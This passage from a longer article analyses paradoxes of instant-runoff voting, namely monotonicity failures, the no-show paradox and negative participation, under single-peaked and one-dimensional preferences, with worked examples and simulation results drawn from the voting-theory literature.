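The limit may also change how voters fill in their ballots. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a Minneapolis voter who worries that none of their three favourites can win, and so fills all three places with stronger candidates they like less. Recounting shortened ballots cannot detect this, because the method keeps the top names the same. *Slate Size, Policy Caps, and Ballot Completion in Ranked-Choice Elections*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports a clear change in how often New York voters complete their ballots at the five-candidate limit. This suggests that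 limits affect how many names voters list, but it does not show whether they also affect which candidates voters put first.

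## Can extra support make a candidate lose?

Extra support can make an IRV winner lose, for example in the 100-voter election. There, IRV removes C, and L beats R by 52 to 48. Suppose seven of the 34 voters who rank R C L move L to first place, so that they now rank L R C. L then has 45 first places, C has 28 and R has 27. IRV now removes R, all 27 of R's ballots pass to C, and C beats L by 55 to 45.

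This happens whenever 7 to 11 voters switch. If fewer switch, R still has at least as many votes as C, and if more switch, L has at least half of the votes.

This is an upward monotonicity failure. In reverse order, the same two elections are a downward failure, because C wins at first and L wins after seven of L's supporters move L to last place.

The original ballots meet all three conditions, but the changed ballots meet none, because they include five different rankings and, with three candidates, each condition allows at most four. So whether one-dimensional preferences prevent the failure depends on whether the ballots must meet the condition only before the change or also after it.

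### Three candidates

If the ballots must stay single-peaked, raising the winner never hurts in a three-candidate race without ties. On the axis L C R, the proof has three cases:

- **C wins.** Neither L nor R has a majority of first places, so C would beat either of them in a final round. Raising C can only add to C's first places and take some from L and R. C was ahead of at least one rival and still is, so C is not last. Neither rival can now have a majority, so C wins again.
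- **An end candidate wins with a majority of first places.** Raising this candidate leaves the majority in place.
- **An end candidate, say L, wins without a majority.** This is a center squeeze, so C went out first. Voters who rank R C L cannot raise L, since R L C and L R C both put C last. L can therefore gain first places only from C, who is still last. L then meets R again with at least as many votes as before.

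Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg (1996), in *The likelihood of monotonicity paradoxes in run-off elections*, and Miller (2012), in *Closeness Matters*, prove a result that implies a slightly stronger version. With three candidates and single-peaked ballots, no loser could have won if some voters had ranked them lower. In every upward failure, the candidate who loses after gaining support would win if those voters moved them back down. The changed ballots therefore cannot be single-peaked, whether or not the original ones were.

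The same holds for single-crossing and 1-Euclidean ballots. 1-Euclidean ballots are always single-peaked, and single-crossing ballots are too if each of the three candidates is ranked first by some voter. If only one or two candidates are ranked first after the change, the new winner has a majority of first places. The new winner must already have had a majority before the change, because raising someone else cannot give that candidate more first places.

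This guarantee depends on the strict definition of a monotonicity failure, in which voters raise one candidate and keep the others in the same order. A voter who moves from the right of the line to the left would more naturally switch from R C L to L C R. If seven voters do this, L, C and R again have 45, 28 and 27 first places, and C again beats L by 55 to 45. L loses the election despite gaining support against both rivals, and all the ballots still fit on a line. This does not count as a monotonicity failure because the seven voters have also moved C above R.

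Miller's imaginary sequel to the 2009 Burlington election raises the same issue. In a simplified version of the count, the Democrat is eliminated first and the Progressive wins. Republicans who make up 13% of the electorate then leave town, and the same number of Progressives replace them. The Republican is now eliminated first, and the Democrat beats the Progressive by 53% to 47%. An earlier draft, *Monotonicity Failure in IRV Elections with Three Candidates* (2012), has a footnote explaining that the example meets the definition only if the newcomers rank the Republican second. They would more plausibly rank the Democrat second, but the Progressive would lose either way.

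### Four candidates on a line

The proofs by Lepelley and colleagues and by Miller cover only three candidates. With four, extra support can make the winner lose even if every ballot fits the same positions on a line before and after the change. There seems to be no published example of this, but 69 voters are enough for one. Put candidates T, U, V and X at 0, 4, 6 and 8:

| Voters | Ranking | Position |
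|---|---|---|
| 18 | T U V X | Left of 2 |
| 7 | U T V X | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | U V X T | 4 to 5 |
| 9 | V U X T | 5 to 6 |
| 2 | V X U T | 6 to 7 |
| 30 | X V U T | Right of 7 |

X wins. Now suppose the two voters who rank V X U T swap their top two candidates and vote X V U T. The two counts are:

| | T | U | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original ballots** | | | | |
| Round 1 | 18 | 10 | 11 | 30 |
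| Round 2 | 25 | out | 14 | 30 |
| Round 3 | 25 | out | out | **44** |
| **After two voters raise X** | | | | |
| Round 1 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Round 2 | 18 | 19 | out | 32 |
| Round 3 | out | **37** | out | 32 |

In the original count, U is eliminated first. Seven of U's ballots pass to T, who reaches the final round and loses heavily to X. When the two voters switch, V falls below U and is eliminated first instead. All nine of V's remaining ballots pass to U, who then leads T by one vote. T is eliminated next, and its 18 ballots pass to U, who beats X.

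Both profiles are 1-Euclidean, so they meet all three conditions. The two voters only have to move from just left of 7 to just right of it. None of the three conditions therefore rules out monotonicity failures when there are four candidates. The failures can also occur with more candidates, because one can add any number of them far to the right, where nobody ranks them first and IRV removes them before anyone else. They can occur in large electorates too, since multiplying every group by 1,000 gives the same result with margins of at least 1,000 votes.

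With three candidates, an end candidate who wins without a majority can take first-place votes only from the central candidate, who is already last. Here X takes them from V, who is not last, which changes who is eliminated first.

V is the Condorcet winner on both sets of ballots, but IRV doesn't elect V on either. If a method always elects the Condorcet winner, extra support cannot make its winner lose under any of the three conditions, because a Condorcet winner who rises on some ballots still beats every other candidate. The same is true of the Coombs rule as long as the ballots stay single-peaked.

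### When a three-candidate election is vulnerable

Studies of how often monotonicity failures occur usually count an election as vulnerable if some group of voters could cause a failure by changing their ballots, whether or not any voters would do so. According to *Stable Voting* (2021), if studies counted only failures that a single voter could cause, the rate would go to zero for every voting method as the electorate grows.

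For three candidates, Miller gives an exact test for upward failures. Let X be the winner, Z the candidate with the fewest first places and Y the other candidate. The election is vulnerable exactly when:

- Z has more than a quarter of the first places.
- Z would beat X head-to-head.

The threshold of a quarter comes from two requirements. If n people vote and candidates X, Y and Z have x, y and z first places, X must take more than y − z first places from Y to put Y last. But X must still have less than half of all first places, or X would win immediately. Both requirements can be met in a large electorate only if x + y − z < n/2. Since x + y = n − z, the inequality becomes z > n/4.

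On single-peaked ballots, a last-placed candidate who would beat the winner head-to-head must be the centrist. An upward failure is therefore possible exactly when there is a center squeeze in which the centrist has more than a quarter of the first places. C has 28 first places out of 100, so a failure is possible here. If C had only 24, L would win outright before taking enough votes from R to put R last.

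This gives an exact rate for evenly spread voters and three randomly placed candidates. The central candidate gets more than a quarter of the first-place votes if the rivals are more than half the line apart. For a central candidate at y, the rivals' positions that meet this condition and also produce a squeeze cover an area of (4y − 1)²/8 if y is between 1/4 and 1/3, and 1/24 − (1 − 2y)²/4 if y is between 1/3 and 1/2. Integrating over y and doubling for the mirror-image cases gives 5/432, and dividing by one-sixth gives 5/72. About 6.9% of these races are vulnerable to an upward failure, while 19.4% have a center squeeze.

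### Does single-peakedness make failures rarer?

Lepelley and colleagues worked out the rates for very large electorates with three candidates. They treated every possible division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely, first for all six rankings and then for the four single-peaked ones. The table shows the percentage of elections vulnerable to each kind of failure:

| | Upward | Downward | Either |
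|---|---|---|---|
| **IRV** | | | |
| Any rankings | 4.51 | 1.97 | 5.74 |
| Single-peaked rankings | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| **Coombs rule** | | | |
| Any rankings | 5.56 | 6.48 | 11.65 |
| Single-peaked rankings | 0 | 4.63 | 4.63 |

They conclude that single-peakedness significantly reduces the vulnerability of both methods. In these calculations, the changed ballots do not have to be single-peaked. If they had to be, every figure in the single-peaked rows would be zero.

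Miller's simulations suggest the opposite. For each sample, he generated 256,000 three-candidate elections with about 30 million voters each. Two samples had the same distribution of first places, with each candidate getting a third on average, but different second choices. The share of elections vulnerable to upward failures was 16.4% when second choices were random and 23.0% when all supporters of the end candidates ranked the centrist second.

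The two studies get different results because they give the centrist different shares of first-place votes. In the model that Lepelley and colleagues use, the centrist gets half of the first-place votes on average and rarely comes last. In Miller's symmetric sample, the centrist comes last in a third of elections. If first-place votes are held fixed, single-peakedness makes an upward failure more likely, because a centrist who comes last always beats the winner head-to-head when no rival has a majority of first-place votes.

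Miller also used the results of 2,642 contests for English seats in Parliament between 1992 and 2010. These elections used plurality voting, so he took first choices from the results and filled in second choices in three ways. All figures in the table are percentages, and "close" means that the last-placed candidate had more than a quarter of the first choices.

| Elections | Close elections | Upward failures, all elections | Upward failures, close elections | Downward failures, all elections |
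|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | | | | |
| Random second choices | 69.0 | 16.4 | 23.8 | 5.5 |
| Single-peaked, equal candidates | 69.1 | 23.0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Single-peaked, weak centrist | 13.2 | 10.6 | 80.5 | 0 |
| Single-peaked, weak end candidate | 13.2 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| **English seats** | | | | |
| Random second choices | 4.2 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 0.3 |
| Second choices from surveys | 4.2 | 1.4 | 33.0 | 0.3 |
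| Single-peaked | 4.2 | 2.2 | 50.9 | 0 |

Most English seats were safe from monotonicity failures because the contests were not close; three-fifths of all seats had a candidate with an overall majority. Even so, the survey-based figure amounts to about seven seats per general election. Miller contrasts his results with a 1996 study by Allard, which supporters of IRV cite to claim that such a failure would occur less than once a century if the United Kingdom used similar elections.

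In the English data, making second choices fully single-peaked also raises the rate of upward failures from 1.4% to 2.2%. It removes the downward failures, but these were already rarer.

### How closeness affects the rate

In Miller's random samples, 10% to 15% of elections were vulnerable to upward failures when the last-placed candidate had just over a quarter of the first places, rising to about 45% when the three candidates were almost level. In single-peaked elections where the centrist was usually weak, almost all were vulnerable when the last-placed candidate had just over a quarter, and the rate fell as the contest became closer because the centrist was less often last.

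Ornstein and Norman (2013), in *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, simulated elections in which 1,001 voters ranked three candidates by distance in two dimensions. The candidates repeatedly changed position to win more first-place votes. Between 0.7% and 51% of all elections, and between 15% and 51% of close ones, were vulnerable to upward failure, depending on how the voters were distributed and how long the candidates could move.

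The highest failure rates occurred with two camps of voters, one 1.5 times as large as the other. The larger camp's two candidates each received about 30% of the first-place votes, and the smaller camp's candidate received the rest. IRV then eliminated one of the larger camp's candidates, and about half the time that candidate was the Condorcet winner. Majority cycles occurred in at most 0.4% of elections, so nearly all the failures came from IRV not electing a Condorcet winner. This can also happen when voters and candidates are on a line, which suggests that restricting opinion to one dimension would not remove the main cause. But this model has two dimensions, so its figures are not rates for elections on a line.

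Models fitted to real elections give much lower rates. Miller cites work by Plassmann and Tideman in which about 1% of three-candidate elections were vulnerable. In *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) review earlier estimates and find rates of about 1% to 4% for each type of anomaly in real Scottish elections. They also mention that, under a broader definition of the failure, the rate in one theoretical model approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows.

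The rates for single-peaked ballots are all for three-candidate elections, and none requires the changed ballots to stay single-peaked. We therefore do not know how often failures like the one with T, U, V and X occur.

### Does the flaw matter?

FairVote, an American group that campaigns for IRV, argues that it matters little. Its *Monotonicity and IRV* points out that extra first places in themselves never hurt a candidate. In the 100-voter election, L loses because R has lost seven supporters, which changes the opponent L meets in the final round. L would also have lost if those seven had voted for a fourth candidate.

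That describes the count accurately, but it is of little help to a campaign. When the number of voters is fixed, L can gain first places only by taking them from other candidates. L can safely win over C's supporters, but will lose the election by winning over seven of R's. Keskin and colleagues object that a candidate can no longer be sure whether to try to persuade voters, which they consider contrary to a basic principle of democracy.

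FairVote also considers the usual examples unrealistic because the switching voters have to jump over their second choice to support their last choice. With three candidates and single-peaked ballots, they always do. The winner of a center squeeze can suffer an upward failure only by gaining votes from supporters of the candidate at the opposite end, who all rank the winner last. The objection fails with four candidates, where two voters caused the failure by swapping their first and second choices. Even with three candidates, voters who cross from one side of the line to the other can make the candidate they now support lose, although the strict definition does not count this as a monotonicity failure.

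FairVote also argues that monotonicity matters less than "later-no-harm", the property that listing a second choice never hurts a voter's first choice. IRV has this property because it counts a voter's second choice only after the first has been eliminated. Voters who fear that a second choice could hurt their favourite may list only one name, and FairVote thinks this affects real elections far more than monotonicity failures do. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, adds that every fair voting system has paradoxes, and that the methods theorists prefer to IRV are not used in real elections. These are reasons to tolerate monotonicity failures, but they don't address how often the failures occur.

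Miller replies that failures usually go unnoticed because nobody sees the second set of ballots, but a recount could reveal one. Suppose officials first report 45% for the Progressive, 28% for the Republican and 27% for the Democrat, and the Progressive wins. They then find that two percentage points of the Republican's share belong to the Progressive. The Republican drops to last place and is eliminated, and the Democrat wins. The officials would have to announce that the Progressive had lost because of the extra votes.

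Miller also notes that IRV's supporters want it to encourage third candidates. If it does, there will be more close three-way races, which are the most vulnerable kind. The English data came from plurality elections, so the low rate found there may understate the rate under IRV.

Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, defend IRV's violations of monotonicity as a consequence of a principle. When IRV compares two candidates, it counts the ballots of people whose favourites have been eliminated, but not those of people who prefer another candidate still in the race. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, Peltola's supporters therefore had no say in the choice between the two Republicans, Palin and Begich. Hyman and colleagues compare this to a party primary, in which only the party's own voters decide. Any method that draws this distinction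 must sometimes violate monotonicity, because a candidate who loses enough supporters is eliminated, and the remaining supporters then gain a say in the contest between the others.

They also prove that IRV is the only method that follows their principle exactly, so accepting the principle means accepting IRV. The analogy with a primary is harder to apply to the 100-voter election. R's 34 supporters all prefer C to L, but they have no say in the choice between the two. If seven of them switch to L, the other 27 decide the election in C's favour. Those 27 belong to the same political group as before, and they gain a say only because R has fallen one vote behind C.

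## Can voters gain by staying at home?

Voters can sometimes get a better result from IRV by staying at home, and none of the three conditions prevents this. In the 100-voter election, IRV removes C and elects L, whom all 34 of R's supporters rank last. If seven of them stay at home, R has 27 first places to C's 28, so IRV removes R instead. R's remaining ballots then pass to C, the second choice of all R's supporters, and C beats L by 55 to 38.

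The same happens if 7 to 23 of R's supporters stay at home. If fewer do, R still has at least as many first-place votes as C. If more do, L has at least half of the votes.

Unlike monotonicity failures with three candidates, the no-show paradox can occur when all ballots fit on a line, because removing voters preserves the single-peaked, single-crossing and 1-Euclidean conditions. The 93 remaining ballots are therefore still 1-Euclidean.

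### The exact condition for three candidates

With three candidates and complete, single-peaked ballots, a large election is open to the no-show paradox exactly when two things hold:

- There is a center squeeze.
- The winner has less than twice as many first places as the centrist.

To see why, suppose L wins a center squeeze in which L, C and R have l, c and r first places, and k of R's supporters stay at home:

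1. R falls behind C if k > r − c.
2. C then beats L if c + r − k > l, which means k < c + r − l.

Both conditions can hold only if r − c < c + r − l, which simplifies to l < 2c. The 100-voter election satisfies this, since l = 38 and 2c = 56.

If IRV elects the Condorcet winner in a three-candidate race, nobody can gain by staying at home, whatever the rankings. Suppose that A is the Condorcet winner and that some voters who prefer B to A could make B win by staying at home. None of them ranks A first, so A keeps all its first places and stays ahead of the candidate who originally went out first. A therefore reaches the final round, where B must beat A without these voters' support. B would then beat A by even more if they voted, so A could not be the Condorcet winner.

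For voters spread evenly along a line and three randomly placed candidates, integrating the condition over all positions shows that exactly 1/9 of races (about 11.1%) are open to the no-show paradox. By comparison, 19.4% have a center squeeze and 6.9% are vulnerable to an upward monotonicity failure.

### Why Condorcet methods are immune

Mohsin contrasts IRV with methods that always elect a Condorcet winner, which are immune to the paradox under all three conditions. Suppose such a method elects a, and a group of voters who prefer b to a stay at home:

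1. With everyone voting, a beats b, or at least ties.
2. The absent voters all preferred b, so without them a beats b by a larger margin.
3. The remaining ballots still meet the condition, so at least one candidate is unbeaten, and the method elects an unbeaten candidate.
4. That candidate cannot be b, who loses to a.

With an even number of voters, the top candidates may all be tied, and the proof then needs a method that always chooses one of them. Kamwa, Merlin and Top had already proved a version for single-peaked ballots in *Scoring Run-off Rules, Single-peaked Preferences and Paradoxes of Variable Electorate* (2021). Their result covers methods, such as the Coombs rule, that remove the lowest-scoring candidate in each round and always elect the Condorcet winner on single-peaked ballots.

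The restriction on ballots matters only in step 3. When voters can submit any ranking, their absence can turn an election with a Condorcet winner into one with a majority cycle, and the method might then elect b. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates, no method that always elects a Condorcet winner can guarantee that voters never gain by staying at home, even if only one voter may do so. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that 12 is the smallest number of voters for which this impossibility holds.

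### Five candidates on a line

With more than three candidates, voters can gain by staying at home even when IRV would otherwise elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rank five candidates by distance. C, at 0.46, is closest to the median voter and is therefore the Condorcet winner. The table shows the count as a percentage of the full electorate, first with everyone voting and then without the leftmost 8% of voters.

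| | A at 0.12 | B at 0.36 | C at 0.46 | D at 0.74 | E at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone votes** | | | | | |
| Round 1 | 24 | 17 | 19 | 22 | 18 |
| Round 2 | 29 | out | 31 | 22 | 18 |
| Round 3 | 29 | out | 31 | 40 | out |
| Round 4 | out | out | **60** | 40 | out |
| **The leftmost 8% stay at home** | | | | | |
| Round 1 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 22 | 18 |
| Round 2 | out | 33 | 19 | 22 | 18 |
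| Round 3 | out | 33 | 19 | 40 | out |
| Round 4 | out | **47** | out | 45 | out |

When everyone votes, B goes out first and most of B's votes pass to C, who just overtakes A and goes on to win. When the leftmost voters stay at home, A falls behind B and goes out first. All of A's remaining votes pass to B, so C gains nothing and goes out in the third round. B then beats D. The absent voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E, so they get their second choice instead of their third. Any share of absent voters between 7% and 10% would have the same effect.

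Mohsin gives general conditions for this kind of paradox. Call the candidates' positions a, b, c, d and e, and suppose C beats D in the final round when everyone votes. If the voters from 0 to ℓ stay at home, where ℓ is no further right than A, then B wins if:

- D outlasts C unless C gains votes. This holds if D has at least as many first places as C, or if E goes out before both of them and E's votes put D ahead of C.
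- a − ℓ ≤ (c − b)/2, so that A goes out before B.
- b − ℓ ≥ (d − c)/2, so that B, with A's votes, has at least as many votes as C.
- (b + d)/2 ≥ (1 + ℓ)/2, so that B beats D.

In the example, ℓ is 0.08 and the last three conditions are 0.04 ≤ 0.05, 0.28 ≥ 0.14 and 0.55 ≥ 0.54.

To see how often this happens, Mohsin placed five candidates at random 100,000 times. C beat D in the final round in about 5.2% of these elections, and about 19% of those met the conditions. That is about 1% of all the elections, or 2% with the mirror-image case. The paradox can also occur in other ways, so these figures are minimums.

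Mohsin argues that an election with more candidates is also vulnerable if the last five candidates meet the conditions. But the argument holds only if the same five remain when some voters stay at home, and those voters' absence may change the earlier eliminations.

### Single-crossing ballots

Mohsin's conditions for single-crossing ballots describe a center squeeze. Suppose only three candidates have first-place votes, so IRV removes the others without transferring any votes. The voters are lined up from 0 to 1, and the three candidates are numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the order of their supporters. Let t₁₂ be the point where voters switch from preferring 1 to preferring 2, and define t₁₃ and t₂₃ similarly, with t₁₂ < t₁₃ < t₂₃.

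Candidate 2 goes out first if t₂₃ − t₁₂ is smaller than both t₁₂ and 1 − t₂₃, and candidate 1 then wins if t₁₃ is at least 1/2. If a share ℓ of the voters stays at home, starting from the right-hand end, candidate 2 wins instead when:

- 2t₂₃ − t₁₂ ≥ 1 − ℓ, so that candidate 3 goes out first.
- t₁₂ < (1 − ℓ)/2, so that candidate 2 beats candidate 1.

The 100-voter election fits these conditions, with t₁₂ = 0.38, t₁₃ = 0.52, t₂₃ = 0.66 and ℓ = 0.07.

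The assumption that only three candidates are ranked first by any voter is less restrictive than it seems. Mohsin used a computer to list every way of turning one ranking into its reverse by swapping neighbouring candidates, with each pair swapping once. The rankings produced along each way form a largest possible single-crossing set. With four candidates, 62.5% of these sets have exactly three candidates who come first in at least one ranking. The share falls to 35.9% with seven candidates.

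These are shares of possible sets of rankings, not of elections in which a paradox occurs. In 50% of the same sets with four candidates and 20% of those with eight, one candidate comes first in at least half of the rankings. If voters divide equally among the rankings, that candidate has at least about half of the first places. A candidate with a majority wins immediately, and other candidates' supporters cannot change that by staying at home.

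### How often the paradox occurs in simulations

For each losing candidate in each simulated election, Mohsin considers only the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner. Mohsin then uses an integer program, a standard method for problems whose answers must be whole numbers, to find the smallest group of these voters whose absence would make that candidate win, if one exists.

Mohsin, Han and colleagues prove in *Computational Complexity of Verifying the Group No-show Paradox* (2024) that deciding whether an IRV election is open to the paradox is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large election. One-dimensional elections are easier in practice because they contain few different rankings. With 100 voters and ten candidates, none took longer than 90 seconds to check.

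Mohsin generated ballots in four ways:

- **1-Euclidean:** the candidates stand at equal intervals and the voters take random positions on the line.
- **Single-peaked, Conitzer's method:** every candidate is equally likely to be a voter's favourite. The rest of the ballot adds the next candidate on the left or right at random.
- **Single-peaked, Walsh's method:** every single-peaked ranking on the axis is equally likely.
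- **Single-crossing:** random swaps produce a largest possible set of single-crossing rankings, and every ranking in the set is equally likely.

The table shows the percentage of elections with 100 voters in which some group could gain by staying at home.

| Ballots | 3 candidates | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Euclidean | 31.7 | 70.8 | 87.1 | 97.9 |
| Single-peaked, Conitzer | 30.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 97.0 |
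| Single-peaked, Walsh | 0 | 11.4 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Single-crossing | 0 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 20.3 |

The number of voters also matters. With only ten voters, the 1-Euclidean rates are 7.5% for three candidates and 37.3% for ten. A small electorate has fewer possible groups, and one vote often makes too large a difference for a group to be exactly the right size.

### Why the two single-peaked methods differ

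Conitzer's and Walsh's methods allow exactly the same ballots, but they produce very different numbers of voters at the extremes. Walsh's method makes all allowed rankings equally likely, and each end candidate comes first in only one of them, so few voters rank either one first. With ten candidates, 2 in 512 voters cast one of the two extreme ballots under Walsh's method, compared with about a fifth under Conitzer's. Mohsin finds that voters at the ends cause most of the paradoxes under Conitzer's method.

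With three candidates, the exact condition explains both rates. Under Conitzer's method, each candidate gets about a third of the first places, so the centrist comes last in about a third of elections. The winner then has far less than twice the centrist's first places, so the paradox can occur in nearly all of these elections. Under Walsh's method, the centrist gets about half of the first places and almost never comes last.

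The 1-Euclidean simulation resembles Conitzer's because equal spacing also gives every candidate the same expected number of first-place votes, which makes the race unusually close. With randomly placed candidates, the three-candidate rate is 11.1% instead of about a third.

Even under Walsh's method, adding candidates can produce a center squeeze. With seven candidates, the expected first-place votes are in the ratio 1 : 6 : 15 : 20 : 15 : 6 : 1, so the central candidate starts in the lead. IRV removes the two candidates at each end, and all their votes transfer inwards. The remaining three then have votes in the ratio 22 : 20 : 22, which puts the central candidate last.

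One of the other two then wins narrowly. If slightly more than 2 in every 64 voters stay at home, all supporters of the runner-up, the central candidate avoids elimination and wins. With 100 voters, chance often outweighs such a small difference, but in a very large electorate the paradox would be possible in almost every election of this kind.

With five candidates, the last three have votes in the ratio 5 : 6 : 5, so the central candidate usually wins. The rates are lower for even numbers of candidates, at 2.3% for six and 17.0% for eight. Mohsin suggests this is because there are two central candidates, but leaves a full explanation to future work.

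The rates in the simulations mostly reflect how first places are spread among the candidates. They do not show that single-peakedness causes the paradox, because both versions allow the same rankings, yet the rate for three candidates is 0 in one and 30.8% in the other. They also do not show that single-crossing ballots are safer. Every 1-Euclidean election is single-crossing, and 1-Euclidean elections with ten candidates are vulnerable 97.9% of the time.

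### Are unrestricted ballots better?

To judge whether one-dimensional preferences make the paradox more common, we need to know its rate under unrestricted ballots. With three candidates, we can compare the rates exactly. Suppose X wins, Z is eliminated first and Y is the runner-up. Only Y's supporters who rank Z second can help Z by staying at home. Let x and z be the numbers of first places for X and Z, and let y₁ be the number of Y's supporters who rank X second. A large election is then open to the paradox exactly when 2z > x + 2y₁.

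This gives the following rates for very large electorates, all for three candidates:

| Ballots | Open to the paradox |
|---|---|
| **Any ranking** | |
| Each voter picks a ranking at random | 5.6% |
| Every division of the voters equally likely | 4.1% |
| **Single-peaked** | |
| Every division of the voters equally likely | 2.8% |
| Walsh's method | 0 |
| Conitzer's method | 33.3% |
| Evenly spread voters, random candidate positions | 11.1% |

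Kamwa and Moyouwou's *Susceptibility to Manipulation by Sincere Truncation* (2019) gives 5.40% for the second row and attributes this figure to Lepelley and Merlin's *Scoring run-off paradoxes for variable electorates* (2001). The condition above gives 47/1152, or 4.08%.

Restricting voters to single-peaked ballots can therefore make the paradox less common, remove it or make it several times as common. If every division of the voters is equally likely, the rate falls by about a third. If voters and candidates take positions on a line, the rate is two to three times what it is with unrestricted ballots.

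There is less evidence for elections with more candidates. Mohsin and colleagues simulated four-candidate elections with random rankings, but published the rates as a graph without percentages. IRV was less vulnerable than Copeland's method but more vulnerable than two other Condorcet methods, Black's rule (which elects the Borda winner if there is no Condorcet winner) and maximin (which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best). On single-peaked ballots, only IRV had a very high rate.

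They also found that the paradox generally becomes more common as the number of candidates grows, including under models without a one-dimensional restriction. Its increase in frequency from three to ten candidates is therefore not in itself an effect of putting voters on a line.

The paradox is much rarer in real data. Mohsin and colleagues examined 315 collections of complete rankings and found one case under IRV, in an election with 4 voters and 41 candidates.

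### The disagreement with earlier work

With three candidates, IRV is immune to the no-show paradox whenever it elects a Condorcet winner. Dan Felsenthal and Hannu Nurmi suggested in 2019 that this holds for any number of candidates, but Brandt, Matthäus and Saile disproved it in 2022 with a nine-voter election. The five-candidate example above is also a counterexample, and it has every voter on a line and doesn't rely on ties.

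Mohsin offers an election with seven voters and three candidates as a smaller counterexample, but it does not fit Felsenthal and Nurmi's assumption because the original winner is not the Condorcet winner. After the abstention, the original winner and the new one tie in the final round, and the tie-break decides. The absent voter preferred the new winner, so with everyone voting, the new winner would beat the original one head-to-head.

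Kamwa, Merlin and Top reached a more favourable conclusion about single-peaked preferences. They found that with three candidates, single-peakedness "drastically reduces" no-show paradoxes for methods that remove the lowest-scoring candidate in each round, and sometimes eliminates them. Kamwa and Moyouwou describe the remaining likelihood as considerable. Several things explain why Mohsin's rates point the other way:

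- **The spread of votes.** Kamwa, Merlin and Top treat every division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely, which gives the centrist half of the first places on average. In Mohsin's simulations with the highest rates, all candidates have the same expected number.
- **The number of candidates.** Rates above 90% occur only with eight or more candidates, while the earlier calculations cover three.
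- **The method.** Part of the earlier finding concerns other methods. Kamwa and Moyouwou report that with three single-peaked candidates, the Borda run-off, the Coombs rule and the methods between them are all immune. IRV is not among them.

Definitions of the paradox also differ. Fishburn and Brams, who introduced it in 1983, required the absent voters to have identical rankings with the original winner last. Moulin considered only one absent voter. Mohsin allows a group of any size whose rankings may differ.

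With three candidates, Mohsin's broader definition and Fishburn and Brams's agree, because whenever a group can gain, the voters who need to stay at home all rank the runner-up first and the winner last. With more candidates, the two can differ greatly. Only an end candidate can come last on a single-peaked ballot, so Fishburn and Brams's version can occur only if an end candidate wins. The five-candidate example would not count under their definition because the absent voters rank C third.

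Group size matters most in large elections. In the 100-voter election, seven voters have to stay at home to gain. If every group were 1,000 times as large, more than 6,000 voters would have to stay at home, and one person's absence would change nothing. So even if groups can often gain by abstaining, that is little evidence that an individual voter has a reason to abstain.

### Would voters know when to stay at home?

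Mohsin also tested whether small groups could expect to gain by staying at home without knowing how others would vote. In 10,000 elections with five evenly spaced candidates on a line, one to three voters with the same ranking stayed at home. The table shows how often, in per cent, this gave them a winner they liked better or worse, for five of the possible rankings.

| Ranking | One absent: better | One absent: worse | Three absent: better | Three absent: worse |
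|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d e | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| b a c d e | 5.5 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 1.2 |
| c b d a e | 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 16.6 |
| d e c b a | 5.2 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 0.1 |
| e d c b a | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 7.9 |

Voters who rank b a c d e were much more likely to gain than to lose by staying at home, although their absence changed the winner in only a small share of elections. Their absence cannot make b win, but it can cause b to be eliminated earlier. Some of b's remaining votes then pass to c, who may win instead of d or e. Supporters of the central candidate usually did worse by staying at home.

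The most extreme voters also lost more often than they gained in three of the four comparisons in the table. This is compatible with their role in causing paradoxes, because the earlier simulations tested whether any suitable group exists, and that group can be much larger than three.

Part of the pattern comes from ties, which Mohsin breaks alphabetically, favouring candidates on the left. The positions are symmetrical, so voters who rank a b c d e should do about as well as those who rank e d c b a. But a single voter of the first type who stayed at home got a worse result 4.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the second type. Such ties would matter less in a larger election.

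### When new voters elect the candidate they like least

A related problem is the negative participation paradox, in which adding voters who rank a losing candidate last makes that candidate win. Suppose L has 40 first places, C has 31 and R has 29. Of C's supporters, 16 rank L second and 15 rank R second. IRV removes R, all 29 of R's votes go to C, and C beats L by 60 to 40.

Now three more voters arrive and rank R C L. R now has 32 first places, so IRV removes C, and L beats R by 56 to 47. The newcomers get L, their last choice, when they would have got C, their second choice, by staying at home. The same happens with any number of newcomers from 3 to 11.

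The larger election is open to the no-show paradox, and the smaller one to the negative participation paradox. The no-show paradox involves removing voters, so enough suitable ones must have taken part, whereas the negative participation paradox involves adding new voters, with no limit on their number.

McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, give an exact condition for the paradox with three candidates. Let A be the candidate with the most first-place votes, B the IRV winner and C the candidate eliminated first, and suppose A and B are different. In a large electorate, the paradox is possible exactly when A has more than twice as many first-place votes as there are voters who rank B first, C second and A third. The additional voters who cause the paradox must rank C first and A last.

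On single-peaked ballots, this can happen only if B is the centrist:

- If A were the centrist, A would be the Condorcet winner and could not have the fewest first places, so IRV would elect A.
- If C were the centrist, all of B's supporters would rank C second. A would need more than twice as many first places as B, who has more than C. A would then have a majority and win immediately.

So with three candidates and single-peaked preferences, the two paradoxes cannot both occur in the same election, because the no-show paradox can occur only if IRV does not elect the Condorcet winner, while negative participation can occur only if IRV elects the Condorcet winner and plurality would not.

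McCune and Wilson find that, with unrestricted ballots, 7.29% of elections are open to negative participation if every division of the voters is equally likely, and 15.77% if each voter picks a ranking at random. Applying their condition to single-peaked ballots lowers the first figure to 5.6%, so single-peakedness again makes the paradox rarer under this model but does not remove it. With evenly spread voters and randomly placed candidates, the rate is 8.1%.

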